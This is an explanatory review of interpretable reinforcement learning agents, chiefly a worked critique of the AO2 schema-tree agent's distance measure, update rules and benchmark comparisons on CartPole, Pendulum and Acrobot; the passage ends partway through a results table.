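# Reinforcement learning agents without neural networks: how readable they are and how well they perform

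## Policies, benchmark tasks and what it means to read a decision

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In most of the field's well-known successes, a neural network picks the action, and its thousands or millions of weights give a person little idea of why it picked that one. A smaller body of work replaces the network with something a person can follow, such as a tree of yes-or-no tests, a store of remembered situations, a formula or a short program. Even when such an agent performs well, a person may learn little by reading it.

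### CartPole and a policy that fits on one line

CartPole is a common first test for such agents. A pole is attached to a cart by a free hinge at its base, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each step the agent receives the *state*, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical (θ, in radians) and the speed at which that angle is changing (θ̇). The push is the *action*, and the agent receives a *reward* of 1 at every step.

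According to the *Cart Pole* documentation from the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains the task, an episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the agent reaches the step limit. The limit is 200 steps in version v0 and 500 in v1. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so the return is the number of steps the agent lasted.

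Many algorithms train on a discounted version of the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a perfect 500-step episode is worth about 99 instead of 500. Discounting affects what the agent learns, but the scores on these benchmarks are undiscounted sums of rewards.

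A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a CartPole policy that Zhiqing Xiao posted on a public leaderboard. The policy pushes right if 3θ + θ̇ > 0 and left otherwise.

The documentation gives a sample starting state with θ = −0.056 and θ̇ = −0.063. Here 3 × (−0.056) + (−0.063) = −0.231, which is negative, so the rule pushes the cart left. The pole is leaning left and falling further left, so the cart has to move left to get back underneath it. The rule also pushes left when the pole leans right (θ = 0.05) but is already swinging back fast (θ̇ = −0.2), because the sum is −0.05. This push slows the swing before the pole overshoots.

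The rule doesn't use the cart's position or velocity, although an episode ends if the cart strays too far. Someone who understands every symbol in the rule can tell why the agent chose an action, but still has to run the simulation or do some mechanics to find out whether a few hundred such choices will take the cart off the track.

Learning can produce much the same formula. Ding and colleagues trained a tree-shaped policy on CartPole and simplified the result. The weights on the cart's position and velocity were small enough to ignore, so the decision depended on the sign of wθ + θ̇, with w positive.

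### The other tasks, and what counts as solved

CartPole belongs to a collection of tasks introduced in *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which gave researchers a shared programming interface for such problems. OpenAI's staff stopped maintaining Gym in 2021, and the tasks are now part of its successor, described in *Gymnasium* (2024). OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki that anyone can edit, uses the convention that an agent has solved a task when its average return over 100 consecutive episodes reaches a fixed threshold.

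| Task | Numbers in the state | Actions | Step limit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 4 | 2 | 200 | 195 |
| CartPole-v1 | 4 | 2 | 500 | 475 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 3 | 200 | −110 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 3 | 500 | −100 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Pendulum | 3 | one continuous torque | – | none |

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine starts in a valley and must build up speed to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* documentation, the agent loses one point per step, so a return of −110 means the car took about 110 steps to reach the flag, and a car that never arrives scores −200. In Acrobot, a two-link arm hangs from a fixed point, with a motor only at the joint between the links, and the agent must swing the free end above a line. The agent again loses one point per step. The threshold of −100 comes from the Farama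 Foundation's *Acrobot* documentation, as OpenAI's wiki lists none.

In LunarLander, the agent lands a small craft by choosing at each step to fire one of three engines or none. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the reward rises as the craft nears the pad, slows down and levels out. Firing the engines lowers the reward slightly, a crash subtracts 100 points and coming to rest adds 100.

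In Pendulum, the agent swings a rod upright and holds it there with limited torque. The Farama Foundation defines the cost of each step as θ² + 0.1θ̇² + 0.001 × torque², so returns are negative and the best possible return is zero. The entries on the wiki have average returns between about −152 and −107.

Harder tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed robots in which an action is a set of continuous joint torques. Hopper, a one-legged robot, has 11 numbers in its state and 3 torques. The running HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d each have 17 numbers and 6 torques. The Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation lists 348 numbers and 17 torques. An older version of the task had 376 numbers, so two papers that report results on Humanoid may not have used the same task.

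Thresholds for the robot tasks are not firmly established. The wiki has none for Walker2d or Humanoid. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) lowered Hopper's threshold from 3,800 to 2,000. They called the change subjective and pointed out that one publicly available trained network scored only 2,200.

Atari games are the last group. The agent usually receives the screen as an image, but some versions give it a list of objects and their positions instead. In the versions Kohler and colleagues used, this list contains 20 numbers for Pong, 180 for Seaquest and 452 for Breakout. They set each game's threshold at the lower of a human score and a trained network's score, which gave 14 for Pong and 2,000 for Seaquest.

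Passing one of these thresholds doesn't mean much on the small tasks. The wiki lists fixed formulas by Xiao that solve MountainCar, and even the two-legged BipedalWalker with its 24 inputs, without any training episodes. A readable agent that solves MountainCar has matched something a person could write down. Scores on Humanoid or Seaquest are better evidence of what a readable form can do when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

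The comparison scores mostly come from three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use a neural network to represent the policy or estimate how good actions are. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, DQN moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN needs a fixed list of actions to compare, so it suits CartPole and Atari but not tasks where the agent sets joint torques.

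PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts a policy network directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits each update so that the policy doesn't change too much at once. SAC (soft actor-critic), a common choice for the robots, uses one network to choose continuous actions and others to estimate their value. A bonus for varied behaviour keeps the agent exploring.

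### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

The one-line CartPole rule is *interpretable by construction* because the rule a person reads is the same rule that chooses the actions. The alternative is to keep the neural network and use another method to explain it, which gives a *post-hoc explanation*. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes an example from reinforcement learning in which one model learned to play and a second learned to describe the first model's strategy by imitating human players' explanations. Nothing in that training made the descriptions match the reasons for the first model's moves, so a description could sound plausible and still be wrong.

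*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on such accounts. If an explanation agreed completely with what the network computes, it could replace the network. An explanation that exists alongside a network must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which 10% of cases to distrust.

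Even if a second model matches the first one's outputs, it can misrepresent how the first one works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well by using race, and a judge who read it would misunderstand how the first model makes its predictions.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate on structured data with meaningful features. In a project on failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that needs more than 130 inputs.

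The argument about faithfulness applies unchanged to policies, but the argument about accuracy is harder to apply because Rudin's evidence comes from single predictions, while a policy's actions affect the situations it faces later. CartPole and LunarLander resemble Rudin's favourable cases in that their inputs are named physical quantities. Atari's pixel inputs do not, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power for transparency without good reason. Whether a readable policy performs worse has to be measured on each task.

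### What a person can follow

A policy can be called readable in several senses. In an essay, Lipton complained that researchers claimed interpretability without saying which sense they meant. The essay's distinctions are still in use, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees because of them.

Lipton uses *simulatability* to mean a person's ability to take a model's inputs and work through the model by hand in reasonable time. Following one decision can be easy even when reading the whole policy is impractical. For example, a full binary tree ten levels deep reaches any one action after ten tests but contains 1,023 tests in total. Kohler and colleagues later used computing time per decision as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

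A model's size affects its readability more than its type does. Lipton argues that no class of model is readable in itself, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Memory-based agents also become harder to read as they grow. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts nearest-neighbour methods as transparent in their procedure, because anyone can understand the instruction to find the most similar stored case and copy its answer. However, nobody could carry out that instruction by hand with 100,000 stored cases.

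Understanding each part is a separate matter, which Lipton calls *decomposability*. Every input, weight and test should have a meaning of its own. A policy for MountainCar that Kohler and colleagues print shows how this can fail in a model that is otherwise easy to follow. It computes a score for each action from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the highest:

- accelerate left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
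- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- accelerate right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is at x = 0, partway up the right-hand slope, and moving right at v = 0.05, the scores are −0.97, 0.50 and 0.47, so the policy coasts. This is odd, because the flag is straight ahead and the agent loses a point at every step. A reader can find the oddity with a pocket calculator, which is an advantage over a large network. But the reader cannot tell why velocity has a weight of 22.592 in the score for coasting.

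Lipton's third notion, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training method, for instance whether it provably settles on a single answer, so it matters less for reading a finished policy. Lipton also set reinforcement learning aside and wrote about models that make one prediction at a time. An agent in LunarLander, by contrast, may make 1,000 decisions in an episode, so checking a whole landing by hand is tedious even if each decision takes only a few seconds to work through.

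### Where the neural network comes in

Many readable policies owe something to a neural network, and their scores mean different things depending on what they owe.

A *network-free* agent uses no neural network at any stage. Examples are a tree that an evolutionary search improves by trial and error, and a memory that the agent fills as it plays. Other methods use a *network in training only*. They typically use distillation, which trains a network (the teacher), records what it does in many states, and fits a small tree or formula to those choices. Afterwards, only the tree or formula runs. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies this way, some of them small networks. Other methods in this group can use a network to estimate values while a tree learns, or to write candidate programs.

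An agent with a *network deployed* still needs the network when it acts. Such agents include ordinary DQN, PPO and SAC agents, and mixed systems in which a network identifies objects in an image and a readable program chooses an action based on them. In a mixed system, a reader can tell from the program why those objects led to that action, but not whether the network identified them correctly.

Surveys often divide these methods differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates 54 works that learn a readable policy directly from 34 that fit one to an opaque policy. Policies in the first group are not copied from an opaque policy, but their training may still have used a neural network.

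If a distilled tree replaces the network, it is interpretable by construction, and a person who reads it knows exactly what the agent will do. If the same tree is used to explain the network, it is a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objections apply. Ding and colleagues also found that trees fitted to the same data under the same settings differed in their structure and in which features they treated as important, which is a further problem with using them as explanations.

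How a policy was produced affects what its score shows about the performance lost by making it readable. If a tree distilled from a neural network scores 500 on CartPole-v1, then a tree of that size can represent a perfect policy, and the readable form loses no performance on that task. The score is not evidence that a method without a network could have found the tree. If such a method searches among trees of the same size and stops at 300, the search has failed to find a better tree that exists. A poor score from a distilled tree is harder to explain, because the tree may be too small for the task or the copying may have gone wrong, for example because the tree reached states that its teacher never visited. A distilled tree's training experience also includes every episode its teacher played, which matters when comparing how much training different methods need.

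## How the schema-tree agent stores situations and chooses actions

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Inspired by Piaget's Theory of Cognitive Development* (Hakimzadeh, Xue and Setoodeh, 2021) describes AO2 ("Abstraction via Options of Options"), an agent that uses no neural network. AO2 stores situations it has been in, finds one close to the current state, and takes the action with the best record in that situation.

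The idea is simple, but in four places the paper's formulas and pseudocode contradict its text or leave out a step, so anyone who builds the agent has to decide what its designers meant.

### Ideas from psychology and philosophy

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children build up knowledge in units called schemas, such as knowing how to grasp an object. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Cognitive Development* describes learning in Piaget's theory as an interplay of two processes. In *assimilation*, people adjust a new experience to fit the concepts they have, as when a child who knows only dogs calls a cow a dog. In *accommodation*, they adjust their concepts to fit the experience, as when the same child forms a separate idea of a cow.

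AO2 learns in two ways, which Hakimzadeh, Xue and Setoodeh named after Piaget's accommodation and assimilation. In AO2, accommodation adds a situation to the memory, and assimilation changes the weights on situations already there. The terms are used loosely, because changing a weight alters an existing schema in the light of experience, which is closer to what Piaget meant by accommodation.

A second source is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *language of thought* hypothesis, which holds that thinking works on symbols that combine like the words of a sentence. Fodor set this against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units are the right model of the mind. Hakimzadeh and colleagues count most current reinforcement learning, including the deep kind, as strongly influenced by connectionism. They argue that AO2's building block supports three properties that Fodor thought a theory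 of mind must explain:

- *Productivity*: a limited stock of parts can produce an unlimited number of thoughts.
- *Systematicity*: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
- *Inferential coherence*: anyone who can draw one inference can draw others of the same logical form.

A tree made of smaller trees gives some support to the claim about productivity. Systematicity is harder to find in AO2, as the calculation with CartPole states below shows.

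The psychologist Ulric Neisser described perception as a cycle in which what people know directs where they look, and what they find changes what they know. AO2 follows a similar cycle when it matches a state, acts, observes the outcome and updates its memory. DQN also acts on its value estimates and then corrects them, so the resemblance to Neisser's cycle doesn't distinguish AO2 from the algorithms its designers wanted to improve on.

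### An earlier schema mechanism

Piaget's schemas had inspired AI programs long before AO2. *Suggestions for Genetic A. I.* (Drescher, 1980), an MIT working paper, sketched a "schema mechanism" to model how infants learn in Piaget's first stage, when they explore the world by sensing and moving. Drescher's doctoral thesis, *Made-up minds* (1989), developed the mechanism more fully. *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (Ramstad, 1992) describes it as a learning system that controls a simulated robot and gathers statistics about the effects of its actions.

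Each of Drescher's schemas has a context, an action and a result. For example, a schema might express the belief that if the hand is just left of an object, moving the hand right will make it touch something. Ramstad explains that each belief has a reliability factor, which the system refines as it gathers statistics.

*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of AI inspired by Piaget, lists the ways these schemas grow. The program can chain schemas so that the result of one supplies the context for the next. It can also make a more specific version of a schema, combine several actions into a composite one, or create a "synthetic item" to represent something the robot cannot sense directly. To decide which results to attribute to an action, it uses *marginal attribution*, which compares how often a result occurs with and without the action.

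AO2 is much simpler than Drescher's program. Drescher's schemas predict what an action will bring about, so a reader can see these predictions and check whether they are right. AO2's schemas only link situations to actions by weights. They show which action the agent tends to choose in a situation, but the reader has to work out why.

*An intrinsically-motivated schema mechanism to model and simulate emergent cognition* (Georgeon and Ritter, 2011) describes a later agent of this family. It has inborn drives and learns regularities in its environment, along with hierarchical sequences of behaviour suited to them. AO2 also builds a hierarchy, but from stored situations, and it learns from the task's reward.

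### What AO2 calls an option

The word *option* already had a meaning in reinforcement learning when AO2 appeared. In the framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), an option is an action that lasts for several steps. It has three parts, usually written (I, π, β):

- I is the set of states in which the option can start.
- π is the policy the agent follows while the option runs.
- β is the termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

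In MountainCar, for example, an option might start anywhere in the valley, accelerate left at every step, and stop when the car comes to rest on the left-hand slope. With this option, the agent makes one choice instead of dozens. Sutton and colleagues showed that planning methods and learning methods such as Q-learning can use options interchangeably with single-step, or *primitive*, actions.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an agent may never be able to find a near-optimal policy if options replace its primitive actions altogether. Keeping both gives the agent more choices to search through at every step.

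An option in AO2 is a piece of memory that holds one state, with weighted links that lead to other options and eventually to primitive actions. Unlike a standard option, it has no termination condition, and the agent doesn't commit to it for several steps. Hakimzadeh and colleagues mention the standard definition, so the difference is deliberate, but it can easily mislead readers who know the older usage. "Options of options" means stored situations that lead to further stored situations. A tree of them is a schema, and the memory can hold several schemas.

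According to its designers, the system alone determines the form of this abstraction, without a predefined architecture. The number of nodes is not fixed in advance, unlike the number of layers in a typical neural network. People still set the thresholds that control when a node appears, the weights in the distance measure and the length of the trace used for learning. These settings largely determine what the tree looks like.

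### Measuring how close two states are

To compare the current state U with a stored state V, AO2 computes

s = Wᵀ|U − V|

To compute s, the agent takes the absolute difference between the two states in each feature, multiplies it by that feature's weight in W, and adds up the results. If every weight is 1, s is the *city-block distance*, the length of the shortest walk between two points on a street grid. Identical states give s = 0, and s grows as the states become more different.

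Suppose a CartPole agent is in the state U = (0, 0.1, 0.05, −0.2). The cart is at the centre and drifting right, and the pole leans right but is swinging back to the left. The memory holds two states, A = (0, 0.2, 0.04, −0.3) and C = (0.3, 0.1, 0.05, −0.1). With all weights equal to 1 and the angles in radians, the distances are

- from U to A: 0 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.21
- from U to C: 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.40

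so A is the match. Now suppose a programmer records the pole's angle and angular speed in degrees. One radian is about 57.3 degrees, so the difference of 0.1 in angular speed becomes 5.73. The distance to A rises to about 6.40 and the distance to C to about 6.03, which makes C the match. The physical situation is the same in both cases.

| State | Distance from U, radians | Distance from U, degrees | 3θ + θ̇, radians | Push under the one-line rule |
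|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | – | – | −0.05 | left |
| A | 0.21 | 6.40 | −0.18 | left |
| C | 0.40 | 6.03 | 0.05 | right |

The last two columns apply the one-line CartPole rule, which pushes right when the sum is positive. Suppose the memory has learned the rule's push for each stored state. The agent then correctly pushes left if it matches U to A but pushes right if it matches U to C, so a change of units is enough to reverse its action.

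Changing a feature's units has the same effect as changing its weight. If k is the weight on both angular features, still measured in radians, then the distance to A is 0.1 + 0.11k and the distance to C is 0.3 + 0.1k. The distances are equal at k = 20, and A is nearer when k is smaller than that and C when it is larger. Switching to degrees is equivalent to setting k to 57.3, so C is nearer.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its range. This works for the cart's position and the pole's angle, since an episode ends when either goes too far. But the two velocities in CartPole have no upper limit, so someone has to choose their ranges, and different choices can give different policies. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* quotes Richard Sutton's 1999 remark that learning is easy "if the right features are represented prominently" and hard otherwise. In AO2, W determines how prominent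 each feature is.

A person reading the finished memory needs W and the units, as well as the stored states, to work out which state the agent will match.

Careful weighting doesn't completely remove the difficulty. If the weights are the coefficients of the one-line rule, W = (0, 0, 3, 1), the formula ignores the cart and gives the angle three times the weight of the angular speed. The distance from U is then 0.13 to A and 0.10 to C, so C is nearer, although it needs the opposite push to U. The formula drops the sign of each difference, so it measures how far apart two states are but not whether the boundary between "push left" and "push right" runs between them. The memory can make up for this only by storing more states near the boundary.

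The same formula is relevant to the claim about systematicity. CartPole is symmetrical, so an agent that can catch a pole falling left has in a sense solved the problem of one falling right. The mirror image of U is (0, −0.1, −0.05, 0.2). In radians, its distance from A is 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.89, so A is a poor match for it, and even a successful match would lead to the wrong push. AO2 has to store the mirrored situations separately and learn an action for each. The one-line rule gets both cases right because reversing the signs of θ and θ̇ reverses the push.

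### From the closest state to an action

AO2 first chooses a schema, then searches that schema's descendants, rather than its whole memory, for the option closest to the current state. It then takes the best-weighted action from there.

Searching in stages saves comparisons, but it can miss the closest state. Suppose the agent chooses a schema by how close its root state is to the current state, and two schemas have roots at distances 0.4 and 0.5. The agent searches the first schema and uses the closest descendant there, at distance 0.3, even if the second schema contains a state at 0.1. A reader checking a decision by hand has to search in the same order, because picking the closest state from a complete list could give a different answer.

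After finding a match, the agent compares the weights on the available actions. According to the paper's text, it should take the action with the highest weight, but the formula selects the one with the lowest. For example, if the weights at a node are 6 for left and 2 for right, the agent would choose left under the text's rule and right under the formula.

The text is almost certainly correct, because learning is supposed to strengthen the actions that earned reward, and an agent that chose the action with the lowest weight would avoid whatever had worked. A minimum would make sense if the weights were costs, but the text rules that out. Reading the formula as a maximum is still an interpretation, and a person has to make it to understand even a finished memory. Someone who takes the formula literally would predict the opposite push in every CartPole state where the two weights differ.

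### Accommodation: when the agent adds a node

A memory that stored every state would soon contain thousands of near-duplicates, so AO2 uses a threshold to decide whether a state gets its own node. The natural rule is to store a state if no stored state is close to it.

The pseudocode reverses the test for adding a node. It labels s the "similarity" between two states and adds no node when s exceeds the threshold. This would work if s measured similarity, but s is a distance, so a high value means that the state is unfamiliar. Taken literally, the rule stores states that resemble old ones and rejects new ones.

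On CartPole, this would severely limit what the agent stores. In the task's standard physics, one push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's angular speed by about 0.3. With all weights equal to 1 and angles in radians, successive states are about 0.5 apart. If the threshold were 0.3, the agent would store its first state and reject the second as too different. It would accept a later state close to the first, including an exact repeat, so at first the memory would hold little besides near copies of the starting position.

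The method works if the agent withholds a node when s is *below* the threshold. A programmer could instead keep the printed comparison and convert s from a distance into a similarity, for instance with 1/(1 + s). A distance of 0.21 becomes a similarity of 0.83, and 0.40 becomes 0.71. The two repairs give the same behaviour if the programmer also converts the threshold. Both are interpretations of what the designers intended, since neither appears in the paper.

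The pseudocode for accommodation also does not fully specify where to add the new node. Its loop should move down the tree but never tests the current node's children, so it cannot determine which branch to follow or whether a child already covers the new state.

Suppose that, of the earlier states, C is the root of a schema and A is its child, and that the threshold is 0.3. When U arrives, its distance from C is 0.40, so an agent that tests only the root adds U as a new node. An agent that also tests the child adds nothing, because U is 0.21 from A, which is within the threshold.

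Most plausibly, the agent measures the new state's distance to each child, moves to the closest child within the threshold, and repeats this until no child is close enough. If the node where it stops is also too far from the new state, the agent attaches the state there as a new child. The tree would then grow where the agent meets unfamiliar situations, which fits its designers' description. This procedure is a reconstruction, and other placement rules would also give a working tree.

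On any of these readings, the threshold strongly affects the size of the memory. Suppose the agent stores a state only if it is farther than the threshold from every stored state. Halving the threshold can then multiply the number of nodes by about 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features. That is a factor of 16 for CartPole, which has four features, and 256 for LunarLander, which has eight. The search covers only part of AO2's memory, so the agent may also store duplicates that a full search would catch.

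When setting the threshold, the designer has to balance readability against performance. A large threshold keeps the memory short and easier to read, but it merges states that need different actions. For example, U and C are 0.40 apart and need opposite pushes. If C is in the memory and the threshold is 0.5, the agent treats U as another case of C and never gives it its own node.

### Assimilation: how the weights change

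Adding a node records a situation, but the agent still has to learn what to do there. It keeps a *trace*, a record of its recent choices, which assimilation uses to update the weights. The trace length sets how many choices it holds.

A trace is useful because actions often have delayed effects. In CartPole, a bad push may leave the pole leaning a little too far, and the episode may not end until many steps later. To learn from the failure, the agent has to connect it with the earlier push.

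The printed weight update appears to credit each step only with the reward from that same step. In CartPole, every step earns a reward of 1, including the last push before the pole falls, so good and bad pushes receive the same credit.

The agent's next choices would depend on how it combines the rewards. If it adds them up, an action's weight grows each time the agent takes it in that situation. An agent that picks the action with the highest weight then repeats whatever it tried first, while one that follows the printed formula and picks the lowest alternates between left and right. If the agent averages the rewards instead, both weights settle at 1 and it has no reason to prefer either push. None of these outcomes depends on whether a push helped to balance the pole.

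Crediting each step with its own reward is less of a problem in Pendulum, where the reward changes with the angle at every step. The agent would still be short-sighted. The motor is often too weak to lift the rod directly, so the agent may have to swing it away from the upright position to gather speed, which lowers the reward at first.

The update works if the agent credits each choice with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it, up to the end of the trace. This is also an interpretation, but it explains why the agent needs a trace. With a trace of ten steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the last push before the pole falls in CartPole receives 1, the push before it 1.9, and the one before that 2.71. A push with at least nine more steps after it receives about 6.51. Pushes that soon lead to failure therefore receive less credit than those that keep the pole up, and the weights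 can begin to reflect the difference.

The length of the trace limits what the agent can learn. In MountainCar, where a good episode lasts about 110 steps and each step loses a point, a ten-step trace gives every choice the same credit of −6.51 until the car is nearly at the flag. The agent could learn how to finish the climb, but it would get no signal about the swing to the left that made the climb possible. A longer trace includes the swing, but it also gives credit to poor choices that happened to come before a success, and the agent needs more episodes to average these out.

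DQN avoids this problem because each update uses the estimated value of the next state, so information about a distant reward passes back from state to state over many visits. AO2's printed update has no such term, so on this reading only the trace can pass that information back.

Hakimzadeh and colleagues report that AO2's scores were competitive with those of leading algorithms on three control tasks. But the paper's pseudocode keeps unfamiliar states out of the memory and credits rewards to single steps, so it is hard to see how those rules could have produced the scores. The program they ran probably differed from the pseudocode, and someone who builds AO2 from the paper may end up with a different agent from the one they tested.

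### Memory cleansing

The last part of the method is *memory cleansing*, which removes stored options so that the memory doesn't keep growing. A shorter memory is quicker for the computer to search and for a person to read.

Deleting a node can change the agent's behaviour in states it never stored. If cleansing removes A from the CartPole example, C becomes the closest stored state to U, and the agent pushes right instead of left, even though no weight has changed. The effect is hard to predict from the deleted node alone because it depends on which remaining state becomes closest in each part of the space.

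Cleansing also makes past decisions harder to explain. While the agent is still learning, the node behind an earlier action may no longer exist, and its replacement may lead to a different action. Tracing the earlier action therefore requires a copy of the memory from when the agent took it. If the memory stays fixed after training, the current tree is enough to trace any action taken from then on.

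## The schema-tree agent's scores and how readable its memory is

Hakimzadeh and colleagues tested AO2 on CartPole-v0, Pendulum-v0 and Acrobot-v1. They concluded from the results and an analysis of the agent's behaviour that AO2 was interpretable and competitive with state-of-the-art algorithms. AO2 kept up with the neural-network agents in the comparison, but at least one of those agents scored far below what the same algorithm has reached elsewhere. The evidence for interpretability is weaker, since the analysis involved no human readers.

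### The comparison with neural-network agents

The four comparison agents, PPO, PPOC, DAC+PPO and DAC+A2C, all use neural networks. All except PPO learn options in the standard, multi-step sense. *DAC* (2019) introduced Double Actor-Critic (DAC), which treats choosing an option and choosing actions within an option as two learning problems. An existing algorithm such as PPO or the less advanced A2C can solve both. PPOC also combines options with PPO, but it uses a simpler method to learn which option to pick.

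These are the average returns for AO2, plain PPO and DAC+PPO:

| Agent | CartPole-v0 | Pendulum-v0 | Acrobot-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AO2 | 194.0 | −196.6 | −89.5 |
| DAC+PPO | 196.1 | −204.81 | −69.24 |
| PPO | 191.5 | −241.16 | −214.37 |

AO2 beat PPO on all three tasks and DAC+PPO on Pendulum. On Acrobot, it took about 20 more steps (29%) than DAC+PPO to raise the arm. Its CartPole average is one point short of the v0 threshold of 195, but its Acrobot average passes the Farama Foundation's threshold of −100.

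The paper's text and table differ on which figures are averages and which are best scores. The table's labels are more plausible. According to Gymnasium's *Pendulum* documentation, each episode starts at a random angle, so some start with the rod almost upright, and a competent agent should lose very few points in those. Its best score should therefore be close to zero, and −196.6 is much too low for that.

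The averages have no error bars, which matters most where the agents' scores are close, as on CartPole, where a few unlucky starts could change the order. If every CartPole episode either lasted all 200 steps or ended with a dropped pole at step 50, AO2's average over 100 episodes would correspond to four dropped poles, DAC+PPO's to about three and PPO's to about six.

Scores on Pendulum are noisier. The agent loses π², or about 9.9 points, for each step the rod hangs straight down, so AO2's 8-point lead over DAC+PPO is smaller than the penalty for one such step in a 200-step episode. If returns varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, which is plausible with random starts, an average over 20 episodes would have a standard error of about 22, so the table doesn't show which of the two is better on this task.

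### The weak PPO baseline

PPO's average of −214.37 on Acrobot seems too low to be a fair measure of the algorithm. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) reports −79.17 for PPO on Acrobot-v1, with a standard error of 1.47 over three training runs. That is about ten steps faster than AO2. Vos and Verwer trained PPO for 10 million steps, so a shorter training run might explain part of the difference between the two PPO scores.

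The two papers used the same version of only one of the three tasks, Acrobot. Vos and Verwer ran CartPole-v1, where an episode can last 500 steps, so their CartPole scores cannot be compared with AO2's. In their version of Pendulum, the agent could only apply full torque to the left or right, and PPO averaged −149.29. The ordinary task also allows those two torques, and v0 and v1 of Pendulum behave identically, so a score near −149 should be possible there too. The PPO baseline in the AO2 paper scored about 90 points worse.

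The AO2 paper describes Acrobot's reward as 0 until the arm reaches the line and 1 when it does, which could confuse the comparison further. That reward can't produce a return of −89.5, so the experiments almost certainly used the Farama Foundation's penalty of one point per step.

The baselines' settings may be part of the problem. Hakimzadeh and colleagues took the four algorithms from *DAC* and presumably ran them on their own, since *DAC* reports results on simulated robots and other control problems but not on these three tasks. In the settings published with *DAC*, which follow common practice for MuJoCo robots, PPO collects 2,048 steps before each round of updates. In Acrobot, an episode in which the arm never reaches the line lasts 500 steps, so one batch holds about four failed episodes. Every step in them earns −1, so PPO learns almost nothing about which actions were better.

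An average of −214 would result if 32% of the episodes scored −500 and the rest scored −80. The failures could come from training runs that never began to improve, or from early episodes of runs that later succeeded. An error bar or a learning curve would have distinguished these cases.

The 145-point gap between PPO and DAC+PPO on Acrobot in the AO2 paper is also unusual. *DAC* found that the two performed similarly on three of four robot tasks, averaged over ten runs. It explains that when there is only one task, single-step actions are enough to express the best policy, so learning options as well may only add work. AO2's advantage over plain PPO on Acrobot is therefore probably due more to how PPO was set up than to schema trees.

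DAC+PPO is the more informative comparison. AO2 roughly matched it on CartPole and Pendulum but was clearly slower on Acrobot. This is a respectable result for an agent without a neural network, although both agents' Pendulum scores are below every entry on OpenAI's leaderboard, where entries range from about −152 to −107.

### How far random guessing gets

Two of the three tasks are poor tests of learning. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, gave small controllers random weights and ran each for 20 episodes without training. They tested 10,000 controllers of each type. The simplest type was linear and scored each action with a weighted sum of the state's features.

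More than 3% of the random linear controllers averaged over 195 on CartPole-v0, so random guessing would take about 33 tries on average to find one that scores better than AO2. These controllers have the same form as the one-line rule, except that they may also give weight to the cart's position and velocity. Oller and colleagues called the task trivial.

Random guessing needed more luck on Acrobot. The best random linear controller averaged −75.6, and the top ten of the 10,000 all averaged about −80 or better, ahead of AO2's −89.5. This comparison somewhat overstates how well guessing works, because choosing the highest scorer from 10,000 candidates also favors lucky episodes. Testing them all also takes 200,000 episodes. Still, a linear controller for Acrobot needs only 18 numbers, so a good policy for this task can be very small.

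Guessing failed on Pendulum. The best linear controller averaged −811.6, and the best small network, with two hidden layers of four units each, scored −635.3. AO2 scored −196.6, far better than either, which makes Pendulum the best evidence that the agent learned something difficult. It learned to swing the rod up and keep it there. AO2 didn't reach −140, the score Oller and colleagues used as the threshold for solving Pendulum, based on leaderboard scores.

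### Variants of the agent, and whether the tree helps

AO2's designers also used Pendulum to test four variants of the agent. One took random actions 10% of the time, and another smoothed its actions. A third learned its attention weights, which control how much each feature counts, and the fourth had a deeper hierarchy of options.

| Version of AO2 | Mean return on Pendulum |
|---|---|
| 10% random actions | −168 |
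| Main result | −196.6 |
| Smoothed actions | −212 |
| Learned attention weights | −241 |
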